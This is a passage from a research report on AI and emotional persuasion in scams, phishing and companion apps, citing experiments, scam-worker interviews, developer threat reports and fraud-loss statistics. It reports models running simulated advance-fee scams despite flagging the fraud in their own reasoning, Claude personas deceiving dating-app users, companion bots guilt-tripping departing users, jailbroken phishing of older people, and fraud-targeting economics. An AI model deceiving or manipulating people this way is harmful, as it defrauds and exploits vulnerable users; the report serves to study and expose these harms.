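At least five things may have contributed to the AI's success in the experiment: emotional wording, attentiveness to what the participant wrote, quick replies, memory of earlier conversations, and persistence in restarting conversations that had gone quiet. Prada credited the last two. But the AI partner once forgot a participant's name and at another point introduced itself again, and participants readily accepted its excuses.

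An experiment with 492 German students isolated the first of these reasons much better. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about fifteen minutes answering questions and reading a partner's answers to the same questions. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, some from people and some from an older Google model. A partner therefore couldn't respond to what a participant wrote, remember it or get back in touch, and the AI replied no faster than the human.

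Participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to the human when the questions were personal (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-point scale). With small talk, they felt closer to the human (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference was not statistically significant. A partner's messages can therefore create closeness without any of the other four advantages, at least when the subject is emotional.

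The AI's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people than the human ones, which Kleinert and colleagues count as signs of self-disclosure. Participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. But the personal answers came from only six people and six characters invented by the AI, so some other feature of those answers could explain the link. A fraudster may still benefit from an AI that writes this way, since it can invent any number of personal details.

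Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with real money, in a game where participants could transfer some to their partner. But 47.4% of participants transferred the maximum, which left too little variation for a useful analysis. So this experiment doesn't show that closeness makes people give money either.

Attentiveness probably matters too, given how often people in the week-long experiment mentioned being listened to. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, so a good reply can evidently have this effect without a week of prior conversation. Labelling the replies as AI weakened the effect, as in the experiments on labelled empathy described earlier.

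A supportive chatbot doesn't always do better than a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment in which 296 new university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Unlike the people in the simulated scam, the students presumably knew when their partner was a chatbot, and loneliness is a different measure from trust. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that daily warmth from an AI is enough by itself to build trust.

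To find out what made the difference in the simulated scam, researchers could remove one feature at a time while keeping the rest.

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Emotional wording | Have the AI give the same replies in a matter-of-fact tone |
| Attentiveness | Keep the warm tone but make the replies generic |
| Speed | Delay the AI's replies to match the human partner's |
| Memory | Remove the AI's access to earlier days' messages |
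| Persistence | Let only the participant restart a conversation |
| The request | Swap the two apps for half of the participants |

If removing one feature lowered compliance from 46% to 32%, a drop half the size of the observed gap, researchers would need about 190 people per version to detect it reliably. They would also need a group that receives the request on the first day. Without one, the experiment can't show how much a week of warmth added, because nobody knows how many participants would have installed the productivity app for a member of the study team they had just met.

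## Language models in real fraud: uses, costs and losses

Human scammers already use language models, mostly as a writing aid, to produce the kind of warm messages that the week-long experiment imitated. The greater danger may come from lower costs. A model that is no more persuasive than a person can still increase fraud if it makes conversations cheap enough for scammers to pursue people they would once have ignored. Official loss figures can't show how much language models have contributed to fraud, because victims rarely know whether a person or a model wrote the messages they received.

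### What scam workers use ChatGPT for

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations between 2022 and 2025. Low-level scammers made up 115 of them, and most of these were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews.

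The researchers mapped how one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar split up its work, using staffing data and floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched. Of the staff, 87% contacted targets and won their trust by text. The other 13% ran the operation, took and laundered the targets' money, and looked after the technology. The 87% appears in the paper's abstract as a figure for scam labour in general, but the researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Southeast Asia, and others may divide the work differently.

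Scammers can use emotional scripts without AI. One trafficking victim from Malaysia told researchers that workers copied and pasted scripted dialogues and were taught how to give a target "emotional value".

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly for three tasks. Workers had it polish the tone of rough drafts, for example to sound like an upper-class professional, and translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. They also pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a suitable reply.

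Some managers handed out collections of prompts that had worked well, including one that asked for a Spanish translation in a warm, affectionate tone. This is the clearest sign in the interviews that fraudsters use models to adjust the emotion in their messages as well as the grammar. But fewer than 35% of the 34 interviewees described such collections, and the researchers had no data on whether warmer messages brought in more money.

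The 34 interviewees weren't a random sample, and some may have worked for the same gangs. Even with a random sample, the result would be consistent with about 10% of scam workers not using ChatGPT.

Senior specialists still handled the final stage, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. None of the interviewees reported an operation in which AI agents did all of the trust-building, let alone the whole scam. They said cost was the main obstacle, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model.

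### The cost of an AI scammer

That obstacle may already have disappeared. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher had AI agents run romance scams in a simulated online environment and compared the cost with that of human labour in scam centres. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, cut the cost by more than 90%. Very small models couldn't run the scams on their own, and the leading models resisted doing so.

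The interviewees could have been right about costs at the time. They were describing the price of commercial access in 2024 and 2025, whereas a gang that runs an open model pays the model's developer no fee. But the simulation had no real victims, so it can't show what each successful fraud would cost. If a model costs a tenth as much as a worker but persuades a tenth as many people to pay, the gang spends the same amount on conversation per victim with either.

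Leading models may be less resistant to a request that looks less like fraud. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play a seller who offers free patio furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The instructions did not use the word "scam", and 61% of the 1,200 simulated conversations ended with the buyer paying. Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

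Among the leading models, Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take no money until delivery. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro obtained advance payment in 65% and 75% of their conversations. In 133 conversations across all the models, the buyer paid even though the selling model had recognised a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. In one of these, the model had no furniture but reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver".

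The 61% figure cannot be used to estimate how often people would pay, because the buyers were also models and had been told to want the furniture. Each buyer was a copy of the model playing the seller, so a model that was easily deceived would have appeared to be good at scamming.

The scam also needed very little emotion. Three of the four types of buyer that Squire wrote paid in at least 87% of the conversations in which the model agreed to play the seller. One of these three disliked paying in advance, but usually gave in when the seller offered to take half the fee on delivery. The fourth type wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, and paid only 21% of the time. The seller's instructions did not mention affection, guilt or fear, so a model can carry out a cheap automated fraud using ordinary reassurance.

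### How cheaper conversation changes who is worth targeting

A simple formula shows why the cost of conversation matters so much:

profit per target = chance of payment × average loss − cost of conversation

A scammer breaks even when the chance that a target pays equals the cost of a conversation divided by the average loss per paying victim. If victims lose $10,000 each and a conversation costs $100, a target is worth pursuing only if the chance of payment is above 1%. If the cost falls by 90%, to $10, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

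Suppose a gang can reach three groups of people. The numbers are invented.

| Group | People | Chance of payment | Profit per target at $100 a conversation | Profit per target at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 1,000 | 2% | $100 | $190 |
| Doubtful | 10,000 | 0.4% | −$60 | $30 |
| Unpromising | 100,000 | 0.15% | −$85 | $5 |

At $100 a conversation, the gang talks only to the promising group and defrauds 20 people. At $10, talking to everyone is profitable, and the number of victims rises to 210 (20 + 40 + 150). The gang's profit grows from $100,000 to $990,000, even though its messages are no more persuasive and the share of targets who pay falls from 2% to 0.19%.

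Better emotional wording would instead raise the chance of payment. Suppose it doubled that chance in every group while a conversation still cost $100. The doubtful group would then bring in $80 per target and the unpromising group $30, both less than the cost, so the gang would target only the promising group and defraud 40 people. With these numbers, making conversations ten times cheaper creates far more victims than making them twice as persuasive, though a different mix of targets could narrow or reverse the gap.

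Cheaper conversations also expose people with little money to fraud. A scammer with a 5% chance of taking $500 from someone can expect $25 on average, which doesn't cover a $100 conversation but does cover a $10 one. If scammers used a language model to lower the cost of conversations, they would have less reason to drop people who seem poor or sceptical.

A small scam can break even at a very low success rate. With four of the models Squire tested, the seller's side of the conversation cost less than half a cent per payment. At half a cent per conversation, a scammer who takes $35 from each victim would break even if one target in 7,000 paid, ignoring other expenses.

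But other expenses can limit a scam's growth. If senior staff still have to take the money, a gang with 210 victims needs about ten times as many of them as a gang with 20. A gang that can't find more senior staff might instead use AI to replace the workers who talk to its 1,000 promising targets, which would cut its costs by $90,000 but leave the number of victims at 20. The harm done by cheaper conversation therefore depends partly on whether AI can also take over the final stage.

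### What AI developers have found

AI developers sometimes publish details of the fraudsters they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI divides such scams into three stages: the "ping" (making contact), the "zing" (arousing emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money).

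The zing appealed to very different feelings. Some of the network's messages used romantic language, while others promised risk-free returns or urged people to act before a bonus expired. The fake police officers told people they had committed serious crimes and had to pay a fine, which presumably worked by frightening them. OpenAI did not compare how much money each approach made. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, and its members wrote about individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm those losses and did not know the total.

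Similar cases go back at least to early 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts linked to Cambodia that translated and wrote comments for a romance-baiting network. That October, *Scam operations* (2025) reported that OpenAI had banned networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation.

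Fraudsters have since automated more of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some messages by prompting ChatGPT themselves and left others to an automated chatbot. OpenAI considered this combination unusual.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which a studio in China built more than 20 dating apps. It advertised them as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. A person sending one message a minute for twelve hours a day would send about 10,000 in two weeks, so the same work would take about 234 people.

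Even this operation needed people. The studio paid gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Another AI model suggested messages for the workers to send.

Users paid to keep talking to the personas. Each message drew on an allowance that users could refill with coins bought in the app, so any warmth that kept someone chatting could earn money without a sad story or an explicit request. Anthropic did not report how much users spent, so the case shows how many people an AI operation can reach but not how well its emotional language worked.

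Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed either the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but the model still stayed in character.

Anthropic's (2025) August threat report included an earlier "romance scam bot", which other scammers could use to write dating-app messages. A scammer who uses such a service doesn't need to know how to prompt a model.

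These cases are a biased sample because developers can detect misuse of their own services, but not what a gang does with an open model on its own computers. If gangs move to the medium-sized open models that *Cheap Date?* found to be cheapest, developers could report fewer cases while AI-run fraud grows.

Outside observers may also miss scammers' use of language models. Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found little use of generative AI in romance scams for its 2025 report, although it has seen more since. But every insider Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 used ChatGPT. Both findings could be accurate, because an outsider may recognise an AI-generated photograph but not a message that ChatGPT has translated or polished.

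### Phishing emails written by AI

Phishing messages try to trick readers into opening a harmful link or giving away information. They are easier to study than romance scams because an experimenter can replace the harmful link with a safe one and count the clicks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) compared generic phishing emails with ones written by GPT-4 and ones that people designed using the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting common mental shortcuts. Heiding also worked on *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an experiment on phishing messages tailored to their targets.

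| Type of email | Clicked in the 2023 experiment | Clicked in the 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human design | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

GPT-4's emails did worse than the human designs in 2023, but a year later fully automated emails matched those of human experts. The two experiments used different emails and participants, so the rise in click rate from at most 44% to 54% doesn't measure how much the models improved. The comparison with experts within the 2024 experiment is more reliable, and it suggests that AI can do this work without getting fewer clicks. In the profit formula, that lowers the cost and keeps the chance of success the same.

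Neither experiment isolated fear, urgency or sympathy. The 2024 emails differed from the generic ones in more than emotion, including how well they suited the reader, so the gap between 12% and 54% can't measure the effect of emotion. The researchers left the question of how appeals to authority or liking affect different people for later studies.

A third experiment involving Heiding, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. They had agreed to take part in a study of behaviour and emails, and each received one to three messages. About 11% clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

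That is about 12 people, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 18%. The click rate was lower than in 2024, but the emails and the recruitment were also different, so the drop doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The effect of emotion is also unclear, because the emails came from several templates that differed in more than tone.

To test the effect of emotion, researchers would need to compare neutral, frightening, urgent and sympathetic versions of the same email. If a frightening tone raised clicks from 11% to 15%, they would need about 1,100 people per version to detect the increase reliably, which is ten times the number of older volunteers in the whole study. They would also measure only clicks, and someone who opens a link may still notice the fraud before entering a password or paying.

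The evidence that fear and urgency help fraudsters therefore has to come from elsewhere. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the FBI has warned that lifelike AI chat and fake video make fraud harder to detect, especially when fraudsters cause panic to make people act faster. This warning is consistent with the earlier laboratory finding that strong emotion made people more willing to buy from misleading advertisements, but that experiment didn't involve AI, and nobody in it lost money.

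### Emergencies and fake charities

Many romance scammers ask for help with an emergency instead of offering an investment. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that the most commonly reported story was that someone was sick, hurt or in jail, according to Axios' *4 romance scams to watch out for this V-Day* (2026).

*She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes one such plea to an American victim, Jean Booth. She was expecting her online boyfriend, "Donnie", to arrive at the airport, although they had never met or spoken by phone. Hours later he wrote that he couldn't get a plane ticket and was stuck, scared and in danger. He apologised and asked her for money, as he had before.

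Part of Booth had known that Donnie wouldn't come, so a warning that he might be fake would have added little to what she already suspected. The same plea from a stranger would probably have meant much less to her.

Romance scammers used emotional pleas for money long before language models existed. A model can translate these pleas, adapt them to what the victim has said and produce a new emergency when the last one stops working. But no experiment has compared a plea written by a model with one written by an experienced scammer.

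There is less evidence about fake charities. They aren't among the ten costliest types of crime that the FBI lists for 2025, and none of the developers' cases described above involved one. This doesn't prove that they are rare, because complaints could miss a larger share of charity fraud than of investment fraud. A person who sends £10 to a non-existent shelter expects nothing in return and may never find out, whereas an investor eventually tries to withdraw money.

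A fake shelter would also fit the profit formula for small scams. It could send the grieving appeal to many people and make money even if very few gave £10, without spending weeks building trust.

### Reported losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from the public, publishes the most detailed official figures. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024. The categories in the table overlap. The amounts for individual types of fraud come from IC3, the AI figure comes from the trade news site PPC Land, and the total for online fraud comes from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

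| Complaints to IC3 in 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| Online fraud of all kinds | $17.7 billion |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million |
| Impersonation of government officials | $797.9 million |
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million |

Losses to romance fraud rose by 38%, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. The $929 million probably understates how much money fraudsters take by winning victims' affection. Romance-baiting ends in a fake investment, so some of the losses are likely to be recorded as investment fraud.

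UK victims reported losing £99.4 million to romance fraud in 2024, according to Which?'s *Romance fraud hit £99.4m in 2024*, which used data from Action Fraud, then the national reporting service.

Official figures also miss losses that victims don't report. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) contrasts a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Those estimates depend heavily on assumptions about people who never report, but victims do have good reasons to stay silent. One man in the article lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

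The $893 million was the first separate figure for AI that IC3 had published. It came from 22,364 complaints, or 2.2% of the total, and made up 4.3% of the losses. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 overall. People may be more likely to mention AI when they report the kinds of fraud that cost the most, such as fake investments, so AI may not have caused the difference.

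SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It is probably far too low as an estimate of losses to frauds that involve AI, because a victim may notice a fake video but has no way of knowing that a scammer asked ChatGPT for a warmer translation. If nearly all romance-baiting workers use ChatGPT, as the interviews suggest, most of their victims must have left AI out of their complaints or never complained.

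But the losses that AI caused could be lower than this figure. Some victims may wrongly suspect that AI was involved, or mention it because the fake investment was in an AI company. And even when a scammer did use AI, the victim might have lost the money without it. Suppose gangs that use ChatGPT take $100 million a year and would have taken $80 million without it. AI would then have caused only $20 million of the losses, even though it was involved in all of them.

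The 26% rise in total losses doesn't show how much AI contributed. Losses could have grown because gangs hired more workers, more victims reported their losses or cryptocurrency made it easier to move money. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would have to know what losses would have been without it.

Measuring the effect of emotional wording is even harder. The extra $20 million in the example could come from reaching people in new languages, holding more conversations at once or sending more affectionate messages. In the earlier example with three groups of targets, cheaper conversations led to 190 more victims even though the wording stayed the same. An investigator who knew only the total losses could easily mistake those 190 victims for evidence that the AI was more persuasive.

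Researchers would need records of conversations and payments from before and after a gang started using a model to separate these effects, including conversations that led to no payment. They would then have to compare similar targets, because if the model lets the gang contact more of the less promising people, its success rate may fall even if its messages have become more persuasive.

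## Companion apps that appeal to users' feelings to keep them

Companion apps use emotional language with users who, unlike the victims of romance scams, know that they are talking to an AI. The feelings it expresses are mostly about the user. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines the product as a chatbot built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that several popular apps often respond to a goodbye with guilt-tripping, neediness or a hint of something interesting to come. Such replies kept people chatting longer, usually by less than a minute, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone paid more.

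### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions. Depending on the chatbot, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained at least one. The share was above 50% in the longest conversations, so the people who chat most give an app the most opportunities to respond to a goodbye.

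The researchers then tested six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a prewritten goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They ran 200 conversations per app, and two of the researchers classified the 1,200 replies to these goodbyes.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
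| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app, and including it lowers the figure to 31.2%. Flourish was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. This fits the idea that commercial pressure encourages such replies, though one app is too little evidence to establish that.

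The manipulative replies used six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" |
| Neediness | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember?" |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" |
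| Restraint | 13% | "No, you're not going", as the character grabs the user's arm |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | The character carries on as if the user had said nothing about leaving |

These results don't show that the companies told their chatbots to keep users from leaving. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, De Freitas and colleagues talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when someone leaves. They left open whether the replies came from developers' instructions, training or something else.

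### Curiosity kept people longer than neediness

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time (seconds) | Messages | Words |
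|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Neediness | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five replies kept people significantly longer than the ordinary farewell. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that engagement after a goodbye rose by up to 14-fold. That figure comes from the rise in messages from 0.23 to 3.60, and it is so large mainly because people who received an ordinary farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply added 82 seconds and a little over three messages.

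That reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It expresses no feeling, and a participant who wanted to know what the "one more thing" was had to write back. The needy reply, the closest of the five to a grieving or guilt-inducing charity appeal, had the smallest effect. On average, it added about 26 seconds and less than one message to the conversation.

The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many participants were simply polite, some reassured Jessie or offered to talk again later, and others objected. One person told the needy Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

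Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of "one more thing" kept people chatting. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short, irritated answers. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the increases.

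As in the Delft experiments, participants gave these ratings afterwards, so their earlier behaviour may have affected their answers. Politeness wasn't among the four feelings, but 42.8% of the continued conversations contained a polite response, more than the 30.5% that continued out of curiosity. Politeness may explain much of the effect of the needier replies.

A further experiment with 1,160 people tested the "one more thing" reply after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation, and it worked about equally well at both lengths. Participants who received it reported more curiosity than those given an ordinary farewell (about 68 compared with 51 on a scale of 0 to 100), but they did not expect to enjoy continuing more than the other group did.

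So a curiosity hook can work without a relationship, but neediness might depend on one. People have little reason to feel guilty about leaving a stranger after fifteen minutes, and participants in the simulated romance scam came to trust an undisclosed AI over a week. Neediness could therefore affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year quite differently. Repetition could also weaken these tactics, since a user who hears "one more thing" every evening may stop wondering what it is.

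### What the replies could cost a company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye to an invented company's chatbot, followed by either one of the same five replies or a neutral one. They then rated the company and their own likely behaviour from 0 to 100.

| Reply | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others | Company is liable | Company deserves a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
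| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |
| Neediness | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Pressure to answer | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |

Restraint and neediness significantly raised all four ratings. Pressure to answer raised the first two. "You're leaving already?" raised only liability, and that result (p = 0.03) is weak because the researchers made 20 such comparisons. The curiosity hook raised none of the four, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

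A company that cared only about these results would drop the needy reply and keep the curiosity hook. The needy reply added 26 seconds of conversation but raised users' wish to quit by 24 points.

But the participants read a message from an imaginary app and had no bond with the companion. Users with a strong bond might forgive a needy reply or even like it. The liability ratings are hard to interpret because the neutral reply already scored 58 and it isn't obvious what the company would be liable for.

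### Staying is not the same as paying

The value of an extra minute in an app depends on how the app earns money. Three of the six apps showed adverts, and all except Flourish sold premium features. With adverts, extra time can bring in money directly. With a flat monthly subscription, an extra minute brings in no money directly and uses computing power the company must pay for, so it benefits the company only if it makes the user more likely to subscribe or renew. In the dating apps that Anthropic found in China, each message used up part of a paid allowance, so a reply that prompted three more messages could lead directly to a purchase.

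Suppose an app earns 1 cent per advert and shows one every five minutes. The 82 seconds gained by the curiosity hook would bring in about a quarter of a cent. If one such reply in 3,700 put someone off making a $10 subscription payment, the loss would cancel the gain. The experiments on stated intentions suggest that the curiosity hook doesn't put people off, but they were far too small to detect an effect that rare.

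There are also reasons to doubt that users who stay will spend money. In the petition experiments described earlier, conversations that greatly increased signing hardly increased donations. Writing "You take care of yourself too" to a needy chatbot is kind but takes almost no effort, and someone who does so might respond quite differently to a request for £10 a month.

De Freitas and colleagues recorded time, messages and words, but no purchases. Other work describes designs more closely tied to revenue, but doesn't measure their effect on it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that seem to depend on the user's daily visits and apps that unlock new abilities for people who chat more often. According to Neuroscience News, research on chatbot addiction also criticised "guilt-tripping" messages that appear when someone tries to delete an account. Such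 a message could protect revenue more directly than a reply to a goodbye, because a user who deletes an account stops paying, while one who logs off may return.

A podcast by Tech Policy Press lists "coercive monetization" among the concerns about companion apps. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a 67-page FTC complaint, settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million fine on Replika under European data-protection law, all within 14 months. US legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). But allegations, fines and settlements don't measure how much more people spend when a companion appeals to their feelings.

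An app could measure this easily. It could show some users a plain offer, such as "Voice calls cost £10 a month", and have the companion tell others, "I'd love to hear your voice. Voice calls cost £10 a month." If 2% of users accepted the plain offer and 2.4% the emotional one, the company would need about 21,000 people per version to detect the difference reliably. Replika and Chai have millions of active users, so their owners could run the test in days. They would also need to track cancellations and refunds for several months, since users who accept an offer when they feel lonely may regret it once they see the charge.

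### Attachment, addiction or company

An emotional offer would presumably work best on users with a strong bond to their companion. Researchers disagree about what to call that bond. In a review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues concluded that 12 studies of chatbots and robots showed neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

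Its standard for attachment comes from research on human relationships. People want to stay close to someone they are attached to, turn to them when distressed, feel confident enough to explore the world because of them, and suffer when separated from them. Liking a chatbot or using it daily doesn't meet this standard. Addiction requires signs such as losing control, neglecting other parts of life or continuing despite serious harm, so relying on a chatbot for comfort isn't enough to qualify.

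Some users do seem to show the last sign of attachment, distress at a loss. De Freitas and colleagues note that people reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play, and Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports similar reactions to updates that change a companion's personality. This distress doesn't show that the companion made anyone more confident in the rest of their life, since people can also grieve for a television character.

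The case that chatbots are addictive rests largely on accounts from people who say they are struggling. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish addiction to escapist role-play, to companionship and to endless question-and-answer sessions. The accounts they analysed included failed attempts to quit and damage to work and relationships, which are standard signs of addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also argue for treating heavy use as a possible behavioural addiction, but their paper is a viewpoint and includes no new study of users.

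These accounts are good evidence that some people are in trouble, but they can't show how many. Questionnaires don't establish the number either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey that classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent. A measure that applies to three quarters of users probably counts a lot of ordinary use as dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that there is no official diagnosis to check it against.

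The review by Impram and colleagues has limits too. It covers only 12 studies, two of them not yet peer-reviewed, and the researchers had lost the records of their original search. It concludes that the evidence is insufficient, which doesn't mean that users don't become attached or addicted. Yan (2026) reached a similar view of the wider literature in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rating 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and none as better than moderate.

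A narrower distinction than either label may be more useful for understanding spending. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* separates practical dependence on a chatbot's help from reliance on a particular, familiar partner. If the price doubles, someone who needs help with writing can switch to an equally good chatbot, but someone who relies on one companion may feel that no replacement will do and keep paying, even if the companion never asks them to. Comparing how many users cancel a companion app and an ordinary assistant after similar price rises would give some idea of how much that bond is worth to the company, whether or not it counts as attachment.

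## Laws, developer rules and safeguards against emotional manipulation

Most people would call it manipulative for a companion chatbot to answer a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?", but not for a shelter to say truthfully that it turned away 40 families. Philosophers disagree about what separates the two. Most laws target lies, large losses or undisclosed use of AI rather than manipulation itself, so a chatbot that pressures people into small gifts can often stay legal. Romance scams are illegal, but they are hard to detect because the messages are kind until the scammer asks for money.

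### When an emotional appeal becomes manipulation

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to give them a faulty belief, desire or emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that, in his account, an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. Sadness is a fitting response to families without a bed, so causing it with a true story isn't manipulative, but making a reader feel personally responsible for those families' homelessness would be.

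*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. On this view, someone who openly gives reasons isn't a manipulator, and neither is a robber with a gun, because the other person knows what is going on.

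*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. The paper calls an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that weaken their decision-making. Manipulation harms people's autonomy even if they end up better off. Honest persuasion doesn't harm autonomy, but its outcome can still be harmful, for example if someone donates their rent money to a shelter.

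The three accounts mostly agree about the first two appeals in this table, but the last two are harder.

| Appeal | Noggle: faulty mental state? | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence? | El-Sayed and colleagues: harmful process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true sad story | No, if the sadness fits the facts | No, if the shelter is open about its aim | No |
| A made-up sad story | Yes, a false belief | Yes, the reader can't see the lie | Yes |
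| A true story sent to someone because they are grieving | Only if their own loss distorts how they see the need | Yes, if the shelter hides why it chose them | Yes, if it exploits the grief |
| An AI that says a refusal hurts it | Yes, if the guilt rests on a feeling the AI doesn't have | Only if the reader doesn't realise what the AI is doing | Yes, it misrepresents the AI |

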